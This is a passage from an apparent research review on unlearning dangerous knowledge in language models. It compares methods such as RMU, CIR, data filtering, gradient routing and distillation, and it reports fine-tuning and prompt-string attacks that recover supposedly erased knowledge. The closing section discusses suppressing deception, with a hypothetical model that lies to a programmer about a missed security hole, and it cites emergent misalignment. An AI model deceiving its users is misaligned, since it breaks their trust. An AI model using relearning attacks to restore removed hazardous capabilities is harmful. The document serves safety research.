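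The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Deeb and Roger used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as plain sentences for the unlearning, and kept the multiple-choice form for retraining and testing. Stronger unlearning usually does more damage, so they considered only models whose accuracy on the retained material had fallen by at most 5 percent of its original value, for instance from 60 percent to 57.

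RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unlearned facts considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining brought it back close to its original level for all three methods on all three collections from pretraining. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent, where

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

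Both accuracies are for the tested facts. Dividing by the retrained original model's accuracy is a sensible precaution, because practice with the quiz format can raise any model's score.

The 5 percent limit doesn't explain the failure. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years collection so strongly that accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25 percent, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on dates. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning by adding noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After a longer search for good training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

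Jakub Łucki and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with much less retraining. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model treated with RMU scored 29.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions, and 62.4 percent after training on five samples from the retain set, close to the original model's 64.4 percent. Five samples of permitted text can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the treated model probably still had most of the knowledge.

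Łucki's team also found a string of 100 tokens that raised accuracy to nearly 55 percent when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues doubt that this shows hidden knowledge, because such a string can hold about 1,500 bits and storing the answers to 55 percent of the 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. To show that strings can add information, they trained a small model on the test answers and used it to find a string, which raised the accuracy of the original version of that model from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. But they fitted the string on only seven questions, so it may have helped the model use what it already knew instead of supplying answers.

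### How much of the 88 percent is guessing

A recovery rate of 88 percent sounds as if only 12 percent of the knowledge had gone, but the rate gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose the original model answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly. If unlearning removed everything, the model would still guess right 25 percent of the time, and its recovery rate would be

25 / 60 = 42 percent

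The scale therefore runs from 42 to 100 percent in this example. A rate of 88 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 52.8 percent, and the share of above-chance accuracy that returned is

(52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 79 percent

Choosing the best training settings after seeing the results can also raise a score slightly above chance. If the floor is the 31.2 percent from Deeb and Roger's birthday control, the recovered share falls to 75 percent. So in this example, unlearning may have removed between a fifth and a quarter of the knowledge, or hidden it better than the rest, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of it was still there.

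### The invented birthdays

An early version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some names turned out to appear more than once with different birth years. With unique names, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25 percent, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the facts.

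The attack can recover birthdays that are only hidden. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held them all. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82 percent on those the model was meant to keep, and retraining soon brought it back to 83 percent. This makes it less likely that recovery was low in the main test because the attack failed.

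Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to reverse, and they cite the "wrapper" experiments by Jain and colleagues. But the birthdays are also random, while the other collections contain facts connected to much else the model knows. Either difference could matter, and one data set can't separate their effects. Mixing invented birthdays into a small model's pretraining text would help separate them.

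The result matters for TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Since no model knows these fictitious authors, researchers first teach the facts by fine-tuning and then apply the unlearning method. A method could do well on TOFU and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, the kind that safety applications mostly involve. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) make a related distinction in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They consider TOFU and MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, closer to untraining particular examples, whereas WMDP requires removing a whole capability.

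TOFU can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng and colleagues turned it into a multiple-choice quiz and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the 2,000 questions. Accuracy rose significantly on the other questions, which Phi-1.5 had never seen. They attribute this to shared patterns in the questions. The quiz has ten questions per author, so if they split it at random, some of the gain could also come from learning about the same people. Either way, a rise after retraining on TOFU doesn't prove that the model had kept the facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its unlearning method suffers under an attack that trains on TOFU's forget set itself, which is even weaker evidence that the model had kept them.

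### Why ordinary training undoes unlearning

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning mostly damages representations that the targeted fact shares with other knowledge, rather than the fact itself. Unlearning can make "Paris" a less likely answer to "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, but also by damaging the model's representation of what a capital is, or of the need for an answer after "is". When they computed the weight update for unlearning this sentence in a small Llama model, the update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much as it weakened the Paris sentence. Dangerous biology presumably shares representations with harmless biology in the same way. Later training on almost any biology text repairs those shared representations, and dangerous facts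 that were never themselves removed become usable again.

Measurements by Ataee and Triantafillou fit this explanation. They applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the forget set and 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change on general text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a similar side effect, in which words from the forget set spoil answers to harmless questions that contain them.

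To find out when unlearning becomes reversible, Sondej and Yang also did 50 unlearning runs and attacked each model afterward. Reductions in WMDP accuracy survived the attack if they occurred before the error on harmless text had risen by 0.1 percent. Later reductions were usually reversible. However, Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error to fit these runs. They also use the threshold to explain Deeb and Roger's results, saying that those experiments allowed a 5 percent disruption of the error. Deeb and Roger's limit was on accuracy, so the two percentages are not comparable.

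Xiao and colleagues express much the same idea in terms of directions in the activations. A few "dominant components" account for most of the variation between texts, and texts of many kinds share them. A long tail of "minor components" carries more specific information. The researchers found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k is approximately

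1 − exp(−b × s_k × T)

where s_k is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and b is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2 percent along the second. The model assumes small changes and retraining data that share the dominant components of the forget set, as text on the same subject would.

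Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Erase or Hide?*. They estimate each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. The result is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the positive influence should shrink. In their experiments on facts about celebrities, the negative influence generally grew more than the positive influence shrank. They call the neurons with negative influence "spurious unlearning neurons" because they mask knowledge that other neurons still hold. Later training can disturb this masking. ESD has a similar effect in image generators. Masking and damage to shared representations could both occur in the same model.

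Unlearning may also be reversible because it moves the weights too little. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which gave them a control that language-model studies usually lack. They unlearned unusual pictures of airplanes, and accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50 percent, close to the control's. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to almost 100 percent for several methods, while the control stayed at about 50. Methods that had left the weights close to their original values were generally the easiest to reverse.

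*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how erased knowledge returns in networks that had learned sets of logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the erasure. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports another geometric account, in which NPO leaves a model in a narrow dip of the training loss, so small changes to the weights can move it out again. The suggested remedy is to train for flatter dips, but Xiao and colleagues found that this helped inconsistently and often reduced the model's general ability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes relearning to syntax, the form of the sentences, which would fit with Sondej and Yang's point about shared representations.

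### Remedies that avoid the shared parts

Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), strips the shared parts out of each unlearning update. An update to a weight matrix is the product of the activations that enter it and the gradients that come back from its output. CIR first replaces each list of activations a with

a − Σ (a · v_k) v_k

where the v_k are the average direction and the 24 directions along which activations vary most. It treats the gradients the same way, with 36 directions. What remains should be specific to the fact. CIR then uses an objective related to circuit breaking, applied to the outputs of chosen layers.

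Sondej and Yang report that on WMDP's biology questions, CIR reduced accuracy after an attack 80 times as much as the best older method did. The ratio is so large because the older methods achieved almost nothing. For example, a reduction of 32 points is 80 times a reduction of 0.4. The test was also small, with about 22 biology and 33 security questions by their description of the data split. Some of the accuracy that returned may have come from guessing, since the right answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the 21 security questions on which the attack helped, compared with 14 percent of seven others.

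Xiao and colleagues later tested CIR with Deeb and Roger's method on Llama-3.1-8B. They had a stake in the result because they were proposing an addition to CIR, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. In the table, the number before each arrow is the percent accuracy after unlearning, and the number after it is the percent accuracy after retraining. "Breaking" is CIR's objective without its filtering.

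| Method | Security | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

After RMU and retraining, the model had about 91 percent of its original above-chance accuracy on security, compared with 37 percent for CIR and 20 percent for CIR with MCU added. CIR also did little harm to MMLU scores, which stayed within half a point of the original 65.1 percent, while RMU lowered them to between 45.5 and 56.8 percent. This is good evidence that unlearning can do much better than it did in Deeb and Roger's experiments, even on knowledge from pretraining.

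Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered security accuracy after retraining only from 55.8 to 52.0 percent. To test whether it matters which directions are removed, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead of the dominant ones. Security accuracy after retraining was then about 37 percent, roughly the same as without MCU.

These results don't show that the knowledge was removed. By Xiao and colleagues' theory, MCU works because retraining is slow to reverse changes to the minor components, and recovery could be slow even if the knowledge were only hidden. They leave two other threats for later work: prompt attacks and quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that quantization can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge.

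### Other remedies

MUDMAN, from Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, also tries to avoid collateral damage, but it does so weight by weight. The program trains an adversary, a copy of the model that relearns the forget set, and computes the unlearning update from this copy. Sondej and colleagues suspect that this helps because training can't find and erase knowledge that is dormant. With g_u for a weight's unlearning gradient and g_r for its gradient on the retain set, the program uses

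g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

so it changes a weight only when the change should also help on the retain set. It also rescales the gradients so that unlearning doesn't slow down toward the end.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN, their method, did 40 percent better than TAR, the defense that rehearses fine-tuning attacks. They adapted TAR to their own setup without its first stage, and their largest model had about a billion parameters. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was only 43.5 percent without unlearning, so there was little knowledge to remove. They say Deeb and Roger's test could settle whether MUDMAN removes capabilities, but leave it for future work. In the later CIR paper, Sondej and Yang found a weakness in filtering single weights. In an example with capital cities, filtering whole rows and columns of the weight matrices instead cut the ratio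 of damage to useful unlearning from 33 to 5 percent.

Yang and colleagues propose SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever the opposing influence of neurons grows. They retrained unlearned models on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 ordinary instructions, then tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

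| Method | Llama 3.2, forgotten facts | Llama 3.2, instructions | Qwen 2.5, forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

SSIUU has the lowest score in every column, but its lead over NPO on Llama is small. The lower scores may not reflect any recovered knowledge. Unlearning stopped when accuracy on the forget set fell to 33 percent, yet Yang and colleagues report zero accuracy before the attacks, so they apparently tested only questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Any change to the model's guesses would make some of those answers right. On Qwen, SSIUU's score also rose to 29.4 percent when the attacker had 30 percent of the forgotten facts.

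Siddiqui and colleagues favor large changes to the model's weights, whereas Sondej and Yang want to disturb the model as little as possible. One of Siddiqui and colleagues' methods adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than older methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. TAR added no resistance in these tests. Sondej and Yang report that repairing a damaged language model is prohibitively slow and expensive, so an approach that works for small image classifiers may be of little use for large language models.

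Some unlearning methods mainly delay the return of knowledge. LOCUS, the method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), lowered Qwen3-8B's biology accuracy from its original 64.8 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 other biology questions. After 25 steps, its accuracy was 44.5 percent, compared with 61.0 percent for a model treated with gradient ascent. After 100 steps, it had reached 58.4 percent. The paper describes this as still substantially suppressed, but after correcting for guessing, it is 84 percent of the original accuracy.

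CIR has the best results under Deeb and Roger's test, but only for a few hundred facts. Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in biology and security would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, using data that experts would have to write and keep secret. They also doubt that CIR would work unchanged on tendencies such as deceptiveness. CIR assumes that whatever many texts have in common is harmless, and the representations behind a tendency to deceive may be common in ordinary text.

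## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

Unlearning begins after the dangerous knowledge has spread through the model's weights. Developers can avoid this by leaving the material out of the pretraining data. Models trained this way contain little or no hidden knowledge for an attack to recover, so they can also serve as a control, which most studies of erased concepts and unlearned facts lack.

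### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms, which another language model had collected from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into the training data. The second stage is a classifier that identifies which of the remaining documents are actually about the unwanted topics. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

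Each model trained on 500 billion tokens in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase, which had a higher share of instructive and specialized text. The strong filter removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. That was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent.

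O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with the biology questions from WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and they had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent, so the standard score is a poor measure of its knowledge. They therefore made two stricter tests. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options together.

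On the first test, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. On the second, the filtered models scored near chance. Filtering did not harm their abilities outside biology.

### Fine-tuning a model that never learned

Filtering's main advantage was resistance to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 threat-related documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

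Benign fine-tuning gives a clearer comparison of circuit breaking and filtering. When the researchers trained the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so it had only hidden the knowledge. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training, but their scores did not change.

Attacks on activations raised the filtered models' scores considerably when the models could see the answer options, but not when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has returned.

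Resisting 10,000 steps is impressive compared with other safeguards, but such an attack is cheap if the attacker already has suitable data. In that case, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, one run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, noting that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make.

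### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. The prompt contained the answers, so this result doesn't show that the filtered models had hidden knowledge of biology. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search for dangerous documents, although a person with the same search tool could also find them.

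Circuit breaking complements filtering here because it made the models worse at using dangerous biological information even when the answer was in the prompt. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defense failed, including the two combined.

They also tried training models on false information. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related documents in two ways, one with subtle errors and one with radical changes, and mixed these versions into the final phase of training. Models trained on them seemed slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack, but the false documents had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often even raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the biology-like text helped the models guess, and that documents rewritten one at a time didn't teach a coherent false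 belief.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language, which a model can show without special knowledge. Success in filtering out dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't show that filtering can prevent deception.

### Reserving part of the network

Filters flag some harmless documents and miss some hazardous ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98 percent of hazardous documents only at a setting where 56 percent of what it flags is harmless. A setting that flags less would let more hazardous text through, and a model may learn from it.

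Gradient routing can limit the damage from such mistakes. The developer trains on the dangerous text instead of discarding it, but directs what the model learns from it into a small part of the network, then deletes that part. Shilov and colleagues propose a version called selective gradient masking. The developer first reserves some attention heads and some units of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

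| Text | Parameters the model uses | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | All | Reserved ones only |
| Confidently harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

For flagged text, the program computes the gradients as usual, then sets those for the unreserved parameters to zero, so only the reserved ones change. For harmless text, it switches the reserved parameters off, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

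Earlier gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations instead. This disturbed the training of the remaining parameters, and flagged text could still change some weights outside the reserved part.

#### When the labels are wrong

Dangerous text that the classifier misses goes into the third group, which can change any weight. Shilov and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unflagged. After they deleted the reserved part of the network, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage into the rest of the network was therefore equivalent to less than 1 percent of the unflagged Spanish. With a filter, the leakage is 100 percent by definition,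 because all the text it misses becomes ordinary training data.

The likely reason is that training on the flagged text makes the reserved parameters good at Spanish early on. The model then uses those parameters for unflagged Spanish too, so training on that text mostly changes them. Gradient measurements support this, since Spanish text changed the reserved parameters much more than English text did. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although that is a narrow range of very small models.

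#### The Wikipedia test

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology, and labeled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared this model with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

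The table shows how many biology tokens this took. The last two columns give the performance lost on other subjects, expressed as the share of training compute that was in effect wasted. A value of 38 percent means an ordinary model could have done as well on those subjects with 38 percent less compute.

| Method | Biology tokens to recover, millions | Cost in related subjects, percent | Cost in general subjects, percent |
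|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | – | – |
| Weak filter | 85 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 92 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 | 38 | 5 |

Retraining reversed RMU about seven times as fast as it reversed selective gradient masking. The difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is only 25 training steps, so it isn't very meaningful. More importantly, the model with the deleted part had trained on all the biology articles and still relearned no faster than one that had seen none of them, which is good evidence that the deletion removed most of what it had learned from them.

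Selective gradient masking kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, and left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. Its disadvantage is a penalty in general subjects, which the paper reports as 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. The filters improved performance in those subjects because they replaced the discarded articles with additional general text. Some of the method's resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training weakly filtered models early, at the same general performance as the masked model, and then fine-tuned them. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the two kinds of model relearned at the same pace.

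The models were too small for a test such as WMDP, so all these results measure how well a model predicts text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. When the training program detects unintended behavior, it updates only a removable add-on to the network.

### Copying behavior into a fresh network

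Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that copying an unlearned model's behavior into a new network can give similar protection. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher". For each position in a text, training minimizes

Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to the next token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

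Their first experiment directly tests whether training removes a capability or only hides it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to match the oracle in the same way. When the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that were meant to know only addition and subtraction.

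The network that already knew Korean therefore kept traces of it in its weights, even after learning to imitate almost perfectly an oracle that had never learned Korean. The random network started without such traces and didn't acquire any by copying the oracle.

In practice, developers have no oracle, but they can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes nearly to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. It helped less when the unlearning had been poor. For example, RMU had left the arithmetic model with 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division, and the student could have copied that remaining skill.

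Training a student from scratch costs a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) θ + α β N

where θ is the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets the extent of the damage. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 nothing of the old weights is left. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

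The results were weaker on a real pretrained model. With α = 0.25 and no added noise, UNDO slowed the return of WMDP knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered its MMLU scores by 4.88 percent on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training data. This fits Sondej and Yang's objection that repairing a damaged language model takes too much compute, though a developer who already plans to distill a model could add an unlearning step with little extra compute.

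### Making later learning harder

Filtering leaves a model ignorant but still able to learn. Two recent methods try to make learning itself harder.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use a property of the units in a language model's feed-forward layers. Each unit passes a number u through a function φ, and the gradient that changes the unit's weights during training is

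c × φ′(u) × h

where h is the layer's input, c collects the influence of the rest of the network, and φ′(u) is the slope of φ. In Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.03 at u = −5. If u is very negative whenever the model reads dangerous text, training on that text hardly changes the unit.

They briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on sample dangerous text and choose the units where u rises most. Then they train the original model to keep u below a threshold in those units, suppress dangerous answers, and preserve ordinary ones.

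Li and colleagues tested this on models that had never been trained on 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. The attacker taught the models facts about these authors that differed from the facts the defender had used. The extraction score measures how readily a model reproduces the answers. Among attacked versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that kept at least 90 percent of their usefulness, the highest score was 50.1 percent without a defense, 30.5 percent with the best older method, and 27.9 percent with sealing.

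Sealing made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-9B, whose highest score was 98.4 percent with sealing and 98.5 percent without a defense. When the defender had trained on exactly the facts that the attacker used, the model scored 45.1 percent after five rounds of the attack, compared with 90.9 percent without a defense, but few defenders will know an attacker's data in advance. In a smaller Qwen model, sealing's lead over the best rival defense shrank as the attack went on, and after ten rounds the scores were 5.4 percent with sealing and 5.5 percent with the rival.

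The WMDP results look better, but the attack was probably too mild to show whether sealing adds much. After 125 steps of the attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, biology accuracy was 34.1 percent with sealing and 65.4 percent with no defense. RMU, which earlier attacks had easily undone, held accuracy to 34.8 percent in the same test.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter documents with medical content, up to 20 percent of all tokens, out of the pretraining data but keep some as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these examples. To test the result, they measure how much fine-tuning on medical papers the model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

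| Method | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over plain filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times, with little loss of performance on general text. But even 2 million tokens is a tiny amount of fine-tuning. One reason so little is enough may be that the attacked models also learn how medical papers are written, which helps them predict the text without teaching them much medicine. The unfiltered model they have to match did not get this practice.

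### Larger models

Filtering removes more knowledge from larger models, because they would have learned more from the missing text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text. Some filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical words and phrases within them. Filtering within documents matters because a model can learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

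The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo document filtering. Filtering had a much larger lead in *Deep Ignorance*, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on the subject, the filter and the safeguard it is compared with.

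The effect of scale on relearning is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences much as language models predict words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins and then fine-tuned them on the excluded sequences. Larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens, as a share of pretraining tokens, to fully recover the ability to predict viral sequences. The studies are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

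The cost was low for models of every size. The largest protein model needed at most 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about 80 dollars of computing time. The necessary sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not have the difficulty obtaining data that O'Brien and colleagues hope will protect language models.

### Whether slow relearning proves absence

The results from DETER show that slow relearning doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks knowledge. The filtered model had seen almost no medical text, yet it relearned 20 times as fast as the DETER model, which had seen some of that text and been trained to predict it badly. Missing knowledge can't explain that gap, so DETER's training must have made medicine harder to learn. A similar effect could make an unlearned model seem to know less than it does. A model that is damaged in general may also learn everything slowly.

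Fast recovery can also occur without hidden knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins still rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. In a model that had supposedly unlearned viruses, this would have looked like hidden knowledge returning. But this model had never seen viral proteins, so it must have improved by getting better at the task in general. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The gap had been about 0.12 at the start, so only about a fifth of it closed when both models received the training.

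A probe that detects a dangerous topic is also poor evidence that a model still contains the dangerous facts. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could tell medical words from others almost as well in their filtered models as in an unfiltered one. The filtered models had learned little medicine but could recognize the subject, perhaps because its words were unfamiliar. They were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which requires some medical knowledge.

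Lee and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing their random student with an oracle, a model that had never seen Korean. The student relearned Korean at about the same rate as the oracle learned it, and the two performed equally well otherwise. For large models, such an oracle would require a second pretraining run. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could partly serve as oracles, because O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and the unfiltered versions. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, teach it and a filtered model half of a set of independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, and compare their scores on the other half. If the unlearned model scored higher, the difference would have to come from knowledge that the unlearning had left behind, or from what little the filter had kept out besides those facts.

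## Suppressing deception in language models

A language model deceives when it tries to make someone believe something that contradicts its own information. Deception is harder to suppress than a picture of a church or a fact about a virus, because it does not rely on a separate body of knowledge that a developer could delete. Suppose a model reviews a programmer's code, misses a security hole, learns of the mistake, and tells the programmer that the code is safe. To lie, the model must know about the hole and predict what the programmer will believe. It needs the same knowledge to admit the mistake, and it needs the same skill at predicting how people will react to explain anything well.

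A model also uses these abilities to write fiction or recognize a fraudulent email, so one that had lost the ability to deceive would be much less useful. Developers instead try to change how readily the model deceives people and in which situations. Suppression has therefore failed if a prompt, further training or an unfamiliar situation leads the model to deceive the people it works for, but not if it writes a convincing lie for a novelist who asks for one.

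A little training can change a model's disposition. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Insecure code doesn't teach a model to lie about other subjects, so the training probably changes how the model uses abilities it already has. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different bad data sets produce similar changes in a model's activations, and that shifting the activations along a single direction can either cause the misbehavior or stop it.

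Filtering the training data may not help much with dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues, who had success filtering out dangerous biology, discuss two studies by other researchers that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

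The two studies suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. That would fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works better on precise facts than on general tendencies. Lies also appear in novels, history books, court reports and everyday conversation, so a filter that removed them all would discard much of what a model learns about people.

### Steering toward honesty

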